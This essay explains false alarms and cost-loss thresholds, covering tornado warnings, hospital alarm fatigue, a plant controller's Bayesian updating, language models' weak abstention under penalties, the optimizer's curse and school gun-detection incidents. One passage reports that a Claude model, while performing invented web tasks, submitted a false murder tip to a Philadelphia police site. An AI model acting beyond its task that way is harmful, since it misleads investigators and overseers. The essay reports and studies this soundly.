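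As many as 90% of his calls could then be false. Roulston and Smith estimate that the villagers gave up when about 67% of the calls were false. (They call this the "false alarm rate", but they divide by the number of warnings.) If a third of the calls are real, the expected loss is $200 for staying at home and $60 for going, so the villagers are wrong to stop, but the boy still has to allow for their mistake.

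Suppose he calls whenever the probability of a wolf is above w. Roulston and Smith assume that all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, and that the chance of the villagers responding is also w. Days with a probability below w then account for a share w² of all wolves, so he warns of the remaining 1 − w². The villagers respond to a share w of those warnings, which means that they meet this share of all wolves:

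w(1 − w²)

If responding costs almost nothing, the best threshold is the one that makes this share largest. Its slope, 1 − 3w², is zero when w is 1/√3, or about 58%. Below that, the boy gains more from being believed than he loses by staying silent about less likely wolves. With the cost of responding included, and c standing for C/L, the best threshold is

w = (2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3))/3

For the villagers this is 59%. The same model gives these average costs:

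| Warning threshold | Chance that villagers respond | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Never warn | – | $300 |
| 10% | 10% | $276 |
| 59% | 59% | $199 |
| 10%, if villagers always responded | 100% | $57 |

Raising the threshold recovers only about two-fifths of what the warnings would be worth to villagers who always came.

### How far the 58% depends on its assumptions

Roulston and Smith assume that false alarms sharply reduce the villagers' response. When all probabilities are equally common, the share of warnings that are false is (1 − w)/2, so a response rate of w falls to one half when a quarter of warnings are false and to zero when half are false. Roulston and Smith chose this relationship for its simplicity and say that the real one is poorly understood.

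The paper also includes a more general version, in which the response rate is w raised to a power λ. A λ of zero means that people always respond, and a higher λ means that they tolerate fewer false alarms. If protection is almost free, repeating the derivation gives a best threshold of √(λ/(λ + 2)). This threshold varies widely with λ, from 30% for a λ of 0.2 to 58% for a λ of 1 and 77% for a λ of 3.

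The assumption that forecasts are spread uniformly matters even more, because it implies that a wolf comes on half of all days. For rarer events, Roulston and Smith use a distribution with few high probabilities. Raising the threshold can more than halve the average cost when confident forecasts are common, C/L is 0.01 and people are only slightly intolerant of false alarms. When confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant, it saves less than 5%, because such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which the forecaster can seldom give.

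Roulston and Smith suggest that the UK Met Office's then 60% threshold for early warnings of severe weather might be justified because people comply less with warnings after false alarms. Their own results for rare events make this a weak justification.

Real compliance probably also depends on recent experience. If so, the best threshold changes over time, as Roulston and Smith note. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* models flood warnings this way, with trust depending on the system's recent successes and failures. In the model, more false alarms lead to less preparation and more damage, but this result follows partly from its assumption about trust.

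### Tornado warnings

Direct evidence comes mostly from the United States, where about three in four tornado warnings are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where that share was one standard deviation higher.

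This test is indirect because casualty records don't show who heard a warning or took shelter. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events and asked what they had done. For each additional ten percentage points in a county's false-alarm share, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

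People did not seem to know how often the warnings were false. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings were false in most areas. These ratings did not predict who took action, so if false alarms change behaviour, it is apparently not because people keep count of them. Counties with many false alarms may also differ from others in some way that the analysis missed. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

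A larger online survey of 4,162 residents of the southeastern states found no such effect (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019). A county's actual false-alarm share did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, the share averaged about 88% and was 100% in nearly a third of cases, so the survey could not easily show what happens where most warnings are right.

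### An experiment with icy roads

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) varied the share of false alarms directly. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details. Students managed a road-maintenance company for 60 simulated nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%.

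A computer aid recommended salting above a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Some groups also saw the probability of freezing. LeClerc analysed the decisions of 354 students and calculated each decision's expected cost:

| Aid's threshold | False-alarm share | Expected cost, advice only | Expected cost, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
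| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Always following the aid with the 20% threshold would have cost $920 a night, and salting every night would have cost $1,000. On average, students who saw only the advice did worse than if they had salted every night.

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on cost, trust or compliance, but it cut the false-alarm share by only four percentage points, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a larger cut. Showing the probability at the 20% threshold lowered the expected cost by $59 and raised compliance. Users may also lose much of their trust early. In a previous version of the task, where about 60% of the aid's recommendations to salt were false, students followed its advice for an average of only three nights before abandoning it.

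### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff hear far more false alarms than people in tornado zones do. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) filmed care in a children's hospital for *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*. Fewer than 1% of the bedside alarms required action, and nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond.

The delay is often called alarm fatigue, but a slow response doesn't by itself show that false alarms caused it. Nurses have other patients, and some may judge correctly that an alarm can wait. In *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) noted that little empirical data supported the existence of alarm fatigue in hospitals, despite its reputation as a major threat to patients.

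More recent evidence is also mixed. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital. Those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. We would expect a difference if fatigue builds up with exposure, but a survey this small could easily miss it.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

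Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work when it is silent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether false alarms damage only compliance and misses damage only reliance. The 32 students in the study had to track a moving target with a joystick while watching for a gauge to leave its safe range.

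The gauge left its range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

Students with the false-alarm-prone system took an average of 1.9 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.9 seconds for those with the miss-prone system and 0.8 seconds for those with no alarm. They still agreed with 93% of the system's correct alarms, so the false alarms mainly made them check the gauge before responding. They also tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alarm, even when their own alarm was silent and they could safely have ignored the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system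 as unreliable.

This doesn't mean that a designer should prefer misses in general. The students could see the gauge, so they caught nearly all the failures that the miss-prone alarm missed. A plant operator has no such gauge for a gas leak and would have to watch for a thousand shifts to see a leak. It is also uncertain whether distrust spreads to periods when the alarm is silent. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less with a traffic alert as it gave more false alarms, but they did better at their other task.

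### When a controller learns to ignore its sensor

A controller that updates its estimate of the false-alarm rate, F, can also stop responding. Sometimes it should. Suppose the plant's controller starts with a Beta(4, 196) distribution for F, which has the plug-in average of 2%, and treats the hit rate as exactly 95%. It then records three false alarms in a row:

| Quiet shifts in which the three false alarms came | New distribution for F | Average F | Probability that the next alarm is real | Cheaper action |
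|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Beta(7, 343) | 2.0% | 4.5% | Shut down |
| 15 | Beta(7, 208) | 3.3% | 2.8% | Run |

A controller should judge whether a sensor has become noisier by the number of false alarms per quiet shift. If the sensor's F is 2%, three false alarms in 150 shifts are expected and give the controller no reason to trust it less. Three in only 15 shifts suggest that the sensor has become noisier, and the controller would be right to learn from them and ignore the next alarm. A long run of false alarms means little on its own, because even when a sensor performs exactly as measured, there is about a 40% chance that 20 consecutive alarms will all be false.

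Now suppose the controller ignores silent shifts and learns only from the share of alarms that prove real. It starts with a Beta(1, 21) distribution for that share, which again averages 4.5%, as if it had seen one real alarm in 22. Three false alarms change the distribution to Beta(1, 24) and lower the average to 4.0%. That is below the 4.2% action threshold, so the controller stops shutting the plant down. If the sensor has not changed, there is an 87% chance that the next three alarms are all false, so the controller will probably disable a worthwhile protection within its first three alarms.

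After repeated false alarms, the controller may underestimate the alarm's reliability. If engineers inspect the pipes after every alarm, a real leak will eventually raise the estimate again. If they inspect only after a shutdown, the controller receives no more evidence once it stops shutting down in response to alarms, so its estimate stays too low.

Successful shutdowns can also reduce the system's credibility if the controller records the ones that leave no trace of a leak as false alarms instead of unknown outcomes. The controller also should not use what it learned in fog to judge an alarm in clear weather.

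### Comparing the remedies

**Stating the probability** did best in the road-salting experiment, and Roulston and Smith favour it because it leaves the decision to people who know their own costs. It works less well when the probability is low but action is still worthwhile. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, students who saw a probability of about 17% to 23% salted less often than those who saw only a temperature, although salting was the cheaper choice. Plant staff who read "4.5%" might likewise cancel a shutdown they should allow.

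The display could instead show that the alarm has multiplied the odds of a leak by 47.5. LeClerc cites medical research in which people took more precautions, sometimes unnecessary ones, when given relative figures like this. If the 4.5% probability is calibrated, downstream software can simply compare it with its own threshold.

**Graded alerts** separate strong evidence from weak. Suppose the plant's sensor sent the controller its gas readings and followed the rough curve assumed earlier. A red alert, for readings above the trigger level that costs the plant least, would be real about one time in six. An amber alert, for lower readings that still set off the current alarm, would be real about one time in a hundred. The controller could shut down on red and ask for an inspection on amber. Most false alarms would then no longer cause a shutdown. But if false alarms make people distrust a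 whole system, as Dixon and colleagues suggest, frequent amber alerts could weaken the response to red ones.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. American tornado forecasters now use a higher threshold, miss more tornadoes and give less notice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms has merit. But in their study, he and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times had roughly equal effects on casualties, and concluded that exchanging one kind of error for the other would not save lives. If nobody can override a controller and it does not discount its own sensor, lost compliance is no reason to move its threshold away from C/L.

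Operators can also remove false alarms without making the system less sensitive to lasting hazards. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay before sounding would have silenced nearly all of those, though some may have been real, and it would also have held back every other alarm. Such a delay may be acceptable in a hospital ward but not in a car's automatic brakes. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), nurses who received a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits and switched off unnecessary alarms more often than a control group. They also responded faster than they had before.

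Explaining a false alarm afterwards may preserve trust even if the number of false alarms stays the same. Mackie (2023) advises in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as before. The plant's engineers already inspect the pipes after an alarm, so they could tell the staff whether they found fog, a dirty lens or no cause.

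## How well language models weigh the two kinds of error

So far the plant's controller has been a short program that follows a formula, but an operator could instead use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To follow the cost-loss rule, the model would have to estimate the probability of a leak after an alarm (3.5% with uniform priors), work out the action threshold from the costs (4.2%), and let the plant run because the probability is below the threshold. A model may do one of these tasks well and still fail at another.

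Most experiments use exam questions instead of alarms. The model can answer and risk a penalty, or it can decline. In the plant's case, letting the plant run corresponds to answering, and shutting it down corresponds to declining. Compared with shutting down, letting the plant run gains 1 if there is no leak and loses 23 if there is one.

### Changing the penalty

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to six models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. The instructions stated the score for a right answer and for a wrong one, and declining always scored 0. In the riskiest of the four main settings, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, so a model should have answered only when it was more than 8/9, or 89%, sure. In the safest, a right answer earned 8 and a wrong one lost 1, so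 even a random guess among the four options was worth making.

Telling the models about a high penalty for wrong answers improved their scores only slightly. On graduate-level science questions with the 8-point penalty, the six models averaged −3.66 points per question when they were not told the penalty and −3.47 when they were. Declining every question would have scored 0. Even when a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, the models declined only 6% to 42% of the science questions.

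Wu and colleagues then removed the questions and offered the models a plain gamble with the same payoffs. When the gamble could only lose, the models declined it 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently do the arithmetic, but they rarely used it when they also had to answer a question and judge their own confidence.

Using separate requests to have the models answer the question, state their confidence, and decide whether to submit the answer raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31. Asking for the same steps in a single request did not consistently improve scores. Even with separate requests, the models would have scored better on these questions by declining them all. The six models date from 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models, but later studies have found similar problems in newer ones.

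### Why tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to how developers test models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining, and developers who compare models by these scores will favour the ones that guess. Of ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

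Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and set a penalty to match. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k. A model with probability p of being right can expect a score from answering of

p − (1−p)k

At the threshold, answering and declining should be worth the same. Setting p equal to t and the expected score to zero gives t = (1−t)k, so

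k = t/(1−t)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for 75%.) The formula also reproduces the plant's costs. Letting the plant run is worthwhile only if the controller is more than 23/24 sure that there is no leak, and that threshold gives a penalty of 23. Ordinary test scoring has a penalty of 0, so a controller scored that way would do best to keep the plant running however likely a leak was.

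*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is better. But if a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and declining scored 0, o4-mini would average −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

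Kalai and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 explicit thresholds of up to 90%. All four declined more often as the threshold rose, so they responded to the stakes. But at the 75% and 90% thresholds, each would have scored higher by declining every question. The scores alone don't show whether the models misjudged their chances of being right or misapplied the threshold.

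Ordinary scoring can discourage caution. In one experiment, Kalai and colleagues used a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy on the standard test from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30 with a stated penalty of 1. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. Kalai and colleagues did not train any models with new scoring rules, so the experiment does not show that such rules would produce more careful models.

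### Estimating the odds without using them

Models often have information about their own reliability that they do not act on. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models declined to answer about as rarely at the highest penalties as at the lowest, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding changed almost nothing.

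Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and applied the cost rule to their stated confidence. On very hard expert questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved all ten models' scores. GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale where declining every question scores 0. No model scored above 0, because their stated confidence was far too high. It differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 47 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. The models therefore estimated their chances of being correct poorly, and also made poor decisions given those estimates.

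*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tests models on a choice closer to the plant's. A model must act or hold, with one penalty for acting when the event does not occur and another for holding when it does. The researchers first ask for the probability five times, without mentioning a decision, and average the answers. In a fresh conversation, they give the model the same evidence and the penalties, and ask for both a probability and an action. This lets them distinguish a model that changes its estimate when a decision depends on it from one that acts against its own estimate. They report that base models fail even in this simple setting.

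A model may also become more cautious without following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). At a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the share of questions declined, but the share fell by less than one percentage point.

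Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Without the question, the average rose to 0.18, a similar but smaller improvement than Wu and colleagues saw with gambles. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their decisions about their own answers still hardly changed with the threshold.

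Other models fall between these extremes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B uses its confidence when deciding whether to answer, but gives it too little weight. An extra percentage point of confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the stated threshold. Models can also be too cautious. Moon cites a result from the same research in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

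### Applying the threshold outside the model

An operator can avoid part of the problem by asking the model only for a probability and having ordinary code compare it with C/L. Moon tried this with probabilities recalibrated on questions with known answers. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the code let through answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of questions. With the "I abstain" line instead of the code, the models answered 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold. The code clearly did better at 50%, but the benefit was uncertain at 75% and small at 90%.

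The method depends on calibrating the model on cases like those it will face. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another set with many obscure subjects, the code did worse at 75% than it would have by declining every question. An operator who calibrated a model on staged leaks could make the same mistake, because real leaks may differ.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) works out the effect of a constant bias in a model's confidence when the model can either act or refer the case to a person. If a review counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong action as a loss of 24, the model should act only when it is more than 95.8% likely to be right. A model whose confidence is always five percentage points too high will act whenever its true chance of being right is above 90.8%. At 90.8%, the expected loss from acting is 2.2, more than twice the loss from a review.

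Training the model to follow thresholds is another option, but it was unreliable in Moon's main test. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at an untrained threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%, but adding an instruction to keep replies to a few words raised that to more than 90%. A plant controller trained this way could stop acting cautiously because someone edited an unrelated line of its instructions. Training at four thresholds made the model's answers follow the threshold more closely, but the added instruction still raised the share of questions it answered.

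### When nobody states the costs

A model may have to judge for itself how bad an error would be. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for a wrong answer. Half of the questions had no proper answer, so the correct response was to decline. Other language models set the penalties by comparing questions in groups of four, and their ranking agreed fairly well with a human one (correlation 0.71).

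More accurate models did not reliably make better decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 80% for GPT-5, and its overall score was slightly lower. Letting MiMo V2.5 reason for longer had a similar effect, raising its accuracy from 60% to 74% but lowering its rate of correct refusals from 82% to 58%.

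Lei and colleagues also told four models to consider the risk of each question before answering. For three of them, this helped less than a simple hint about refusing. The models never saw the costs, so they may have misjudged the stakes or failed to act on them. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers need to separate these two failures in medical advice. An operator who has worked out C and L can at least keep the model from misjudging the stakes by giving it both values.

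### What a guess rate leaves out

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Applied to the SimpleQA results of Kalai and colleagues, this measure gives a rate of 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will decline when it doesn't know the answer.

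However, a low rate does not prove good judgement. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, because the measure does not penalise a model for withholding right answers. The rate also depends on the instructions. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 25% to 98% under instructions that only right answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure.

Such rates are weak evidence of how a model would handle physical hazards. A factual question involves no sensor or base rate of leaks, and a single guess rate does not show whether a model's behaviour shifts with the cost of an error. A model that often guesses at obscure facts might still handle an alarm well if the operator supplies the error rates and costs, while one that rarely guesses might ignore a 4.5% chance of a leak because a leak is unlikely. To test a model, the operator would have to give it realistic alarms, vary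 C and L, and check whether it changes its decision at the right point.

### Real alerts and a false tip

In a computer security test reported in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reviewed actual alerts from an attack-detection system and could close those it judged false. It closed about 90% of the false alarms, reducing them from 32.7 a day to about 3. But it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed a real attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks had no open alert left.

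The filter saved analysts from reviewing roughly 65 to 76 alerts. It is therefore worth using only if missing an attack is less bad than having to review about four to six more alerts, which is implausible for a serious attack. We can't tell from these error rates alone whether the model misjudged the evidence or gave too little weight to missing an attack.

A language model can also raise a false alarm itself. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The model wrote that it might have information about the case. Anthropic had asked it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

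The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's report that the model was instructed never to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Neither news account suggests that the model weighed the harm a false lead could do, so the incident is not evidence about how it compares harms.

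The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so it may have been luck that no detective spent time on it.

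## How wrong cost estimates have led to harmful action

When a controller always takes the option with the lowest estimated cost, the actual cost will usually be higher than the estimate. This happens even if every estimate is right on average, because the controller is more likely to choose an option whose cost it has underestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It matters most to engineers designing a controller, who may compare dozens of sensors, trigger levels and cost models before installing it.

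### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose two trigger levels would save the plant the same amount, and engineers estimate each saving with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. They install the level with the larger estimate. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average has no bias, but the gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13, on average. The engineers should therefore expect to overstate the saving by half of that, 0.56. The overstatement grows with the number of options:

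| Equally good options | Expected overstatement, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |

If the plant's engineers tested ten equally good trigger levels and chose the one with the lowest estimated cost, they would underestimate its cost by an average of 4.6 units per thousand shifts, assuming each estimate was off by about 3 units. That error is larger than the sensor's entire estimated benefit, which is 1.87 units based on the plug-in estimates. Testing all ten levels on the same shifts would reduce the underestimate, because the estimates would share much of their error. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors would halve it.

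The effect shrinks when one option really is better. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If each is one standard deviation better than the next, the expected overstatement is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the overstatement is 0.07 and the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

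Overstating the winner's value is a different problem from picking the wrong winner. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two with an identity:

(estimate − true value of the chosen option) − (estimate − true value of the best option) = regret

Suppose engineers choose a trigger level that they expect to save 13 units, but it saves 8 and the best level would have saved 10. Their estimate is 5 units above what the chosen level saves and 3 above the best possible saving. The difference of 2 units is their regret, the saving they lost by not choosing the best level. In simulations of experiments with different numbers of treatments, Berman and colleagues found that uncorrected estimates were the best guide to which treatment to pick. Corrections mainly improved the forecast of how well the winner would do, and mostly when the treatments were similar. Engineers who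 only need to rank equally well-tested settings can therefore use uncorrected estimates, but they shouldn't use the winner's uncorrected estimate to decide whether the system is worth installing.

### Shrinking the estimates

The standard correction moves each estimate towards what is typical of similar options. If V is the raw estimate, m is the average true value of similar options, τ is the standard deviation of those true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error, then

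revised estimate = m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

A precise estimate has a w near 1 and hardly moves, while a noisy one moves most of the way to m. This adjustment is the same operation as starting the plant's false-alarm rate from a prior, and it assumes that the true values and the errors are both normally distributed.

A reader's comment on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how the correction can change a decision. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each has a label that estimates the number. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine have large random errors, and the highest of them reads 60. Those nine boxes all hold 45 coins, so picking the box marked 60 yields five fewer coins than picking the box marked 50. The errors have a standard deviation of about 8. If past boxes held 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5, then the weight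 on the label, w, is 0.27 and the estimate of 60 shrinks to 49, which makes the box marked 50 the better choice.

Shrinking estimates from the same group can change their order only if some are better measured than others. The usual example is a comparison between a new sensor with a short, impressive test record and an old sensor that has run for years.

Another reader objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. The plant's unrealistic uniform prior showed that this objection is serious. Shrinkage corrects for selection only if m and τ come from a realistic group of comparable options. With such a prior, Claxton's rule of choosing the option with the best average result still holds, because the averages are already adjusted for the noise.

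### When an accurate model still promises too much

Engineers often try to avoid the winner's curse by choosing a policy with one half of their data and estimating its value with the other, so that lucky errors in the first half can't inflate the estimate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this can fail when a model supplies the outcomes of actions that nobody took.

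The simplest example has one treatment, which can be set anywhere from 0 to 1. The benefit rises in a straight line to 100 when the treatment is at 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. An analyst has unlimited data from a randomised experiment and fits a straight line through the origin. The line predicts the benefit well almost everywhere, with an average error of about 1.2 points out of 100. But it keeps rising all the way to 1, so the analyst sets the treatment there, expecting a benefit of 99.5 when the true benefit is zero.

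Splitting the data doesn't help, because the error comes from the shape of the model rather than random noise, so both halves give the same wrong line. The model's average error is small because few cases in the experiment fall in the last hundredth of the range, but the optimizer selects exactly that part. Bastani and colleagues describe such a model as well calibrated, which is true only on average, since its highest predictions are badly wrong. They also show that more flexible models can fail in a similar way, because the methods that stop them from fitting noise pull their predictions towards zero where data are scarce.

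They then simulated a real problem, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They constructed the data so that no assignment could beat a random one, yet a published evaluation method still produced estimated employment gains of about 60%. Studies of real refugee programmes had reported gains of 22% to 75%. A large gain estimated with this method is therefore weak evidence of a real one, although the simulation doesn't show that the gains in those studies were false. One of the research teams responded by developing estimates that don't rely on a model.

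Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used data to design a policy and estimated its benefit, 53 relied on a model for the estimate, and 35 of those had used the same model to choose the policy. The safer alternative is to use only past cases in which a random choice matched the new policy, and to give more weight to those in which that choice was less likely. A controller that follows a fixed rule makes no random choices, so its operator can't use this method.

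### A gun alert in Baltimore County

Accidents and near-accidents have happened when people based protective actions on cost estimates that were wrong or never written down. The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert software to search images from thousands of security cameras for guns. Omnilert's staff review each flagged image and forward it to the district's safety staff if the object resembles a gun. The district's staff then confirm or cancel the alert.

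On 20 October 2025 the software flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School who had a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports that the alert went out at 7:04 pm, that three safety officials had cancelled it by 7:06, and that the principal reported it to the school's police officer at 7:17. The officer called the local precinct, and police arrived at 7:23. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that officers with drawn guns detained four students and found no weapon.

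The students sued on 17 November 2026. In their complaint, they allege that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating and that the principal forwarded a screenshot without acknowledging the cancellation notice, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has ruled on these allegations. The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal told the state's inspector general for education that they noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. The inspector general found that zooming in on the image on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message.

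The inspector general also found that fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes this as 99% false positives, which is a slight overstatement because an alert can show a real gun that needs no response, such as a police officer's. But the share of alerts that required a call is the relevant figure for deciding whether to send police.

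Let C be the cost of an armed dispatch and L the loss that it would prevent if the threat were real. If the probability of a real threat is 90%, a dispatch pays when L is more than 1.1 times C. If the probability is 1%, it pays only when

L > 100C

Software can give an alert a 90% confidence rating even when only 1% of its alerts are useful. The rating measures how strongly the software favours one label for an image, and it can be read as a probability only after someone has calibrated it against outcomes from the cameras in use. An alert with a high rating may well be more likely to be right than the average alert, but the public record doesn't show how much more likely.

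The cancellation should have lowered the probability much further. Suppose reviewers cancel 99% of the alerts that don't need police and mistakenly cancel 5% of those that do. A cancelled alert then has about a 0.05% chance of needing police, and a dispatch is worthwhile only if L exceeds about 1,960C. Under the district's procedure, staff were already supposed to take no further action in such cases. The error at Kenwood was therefore in the probability people acted on. They hadn't heard about the review, so recalibrating the software would not have fixed the error.

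L is also easy to overstate, because it covers only the harm that police could prevent. At Kenwood, officers arrived 19 minutes after the alert. Even a much faster response can come too late, as it did in a shooting at another school that used the same software.

### The gun that no camera saw

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. The school's gun detection software, made by Omnilert, gave no warning. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports the company's confirmation that the gun was never in view of a camera running the software.

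The district and Omnilert explain this differently. According to WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the district said the gunman was too far from the cameras. Omnilert said its software didn't malfunction but wasn't in that area because of where the district decided to install it. Either way, the hit rate of the whole system was lower than the software's hit rate for guns in plain view.

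If no camera running the software captured the gun, a more sensitive setting would have produced more false alerts at every school without detecting it. Omnilert has since recommended enabling detection on all eligible cameras where feasible. This addresses coverage rather than sensitivity, though it would also give the software more harmless objects to flag.

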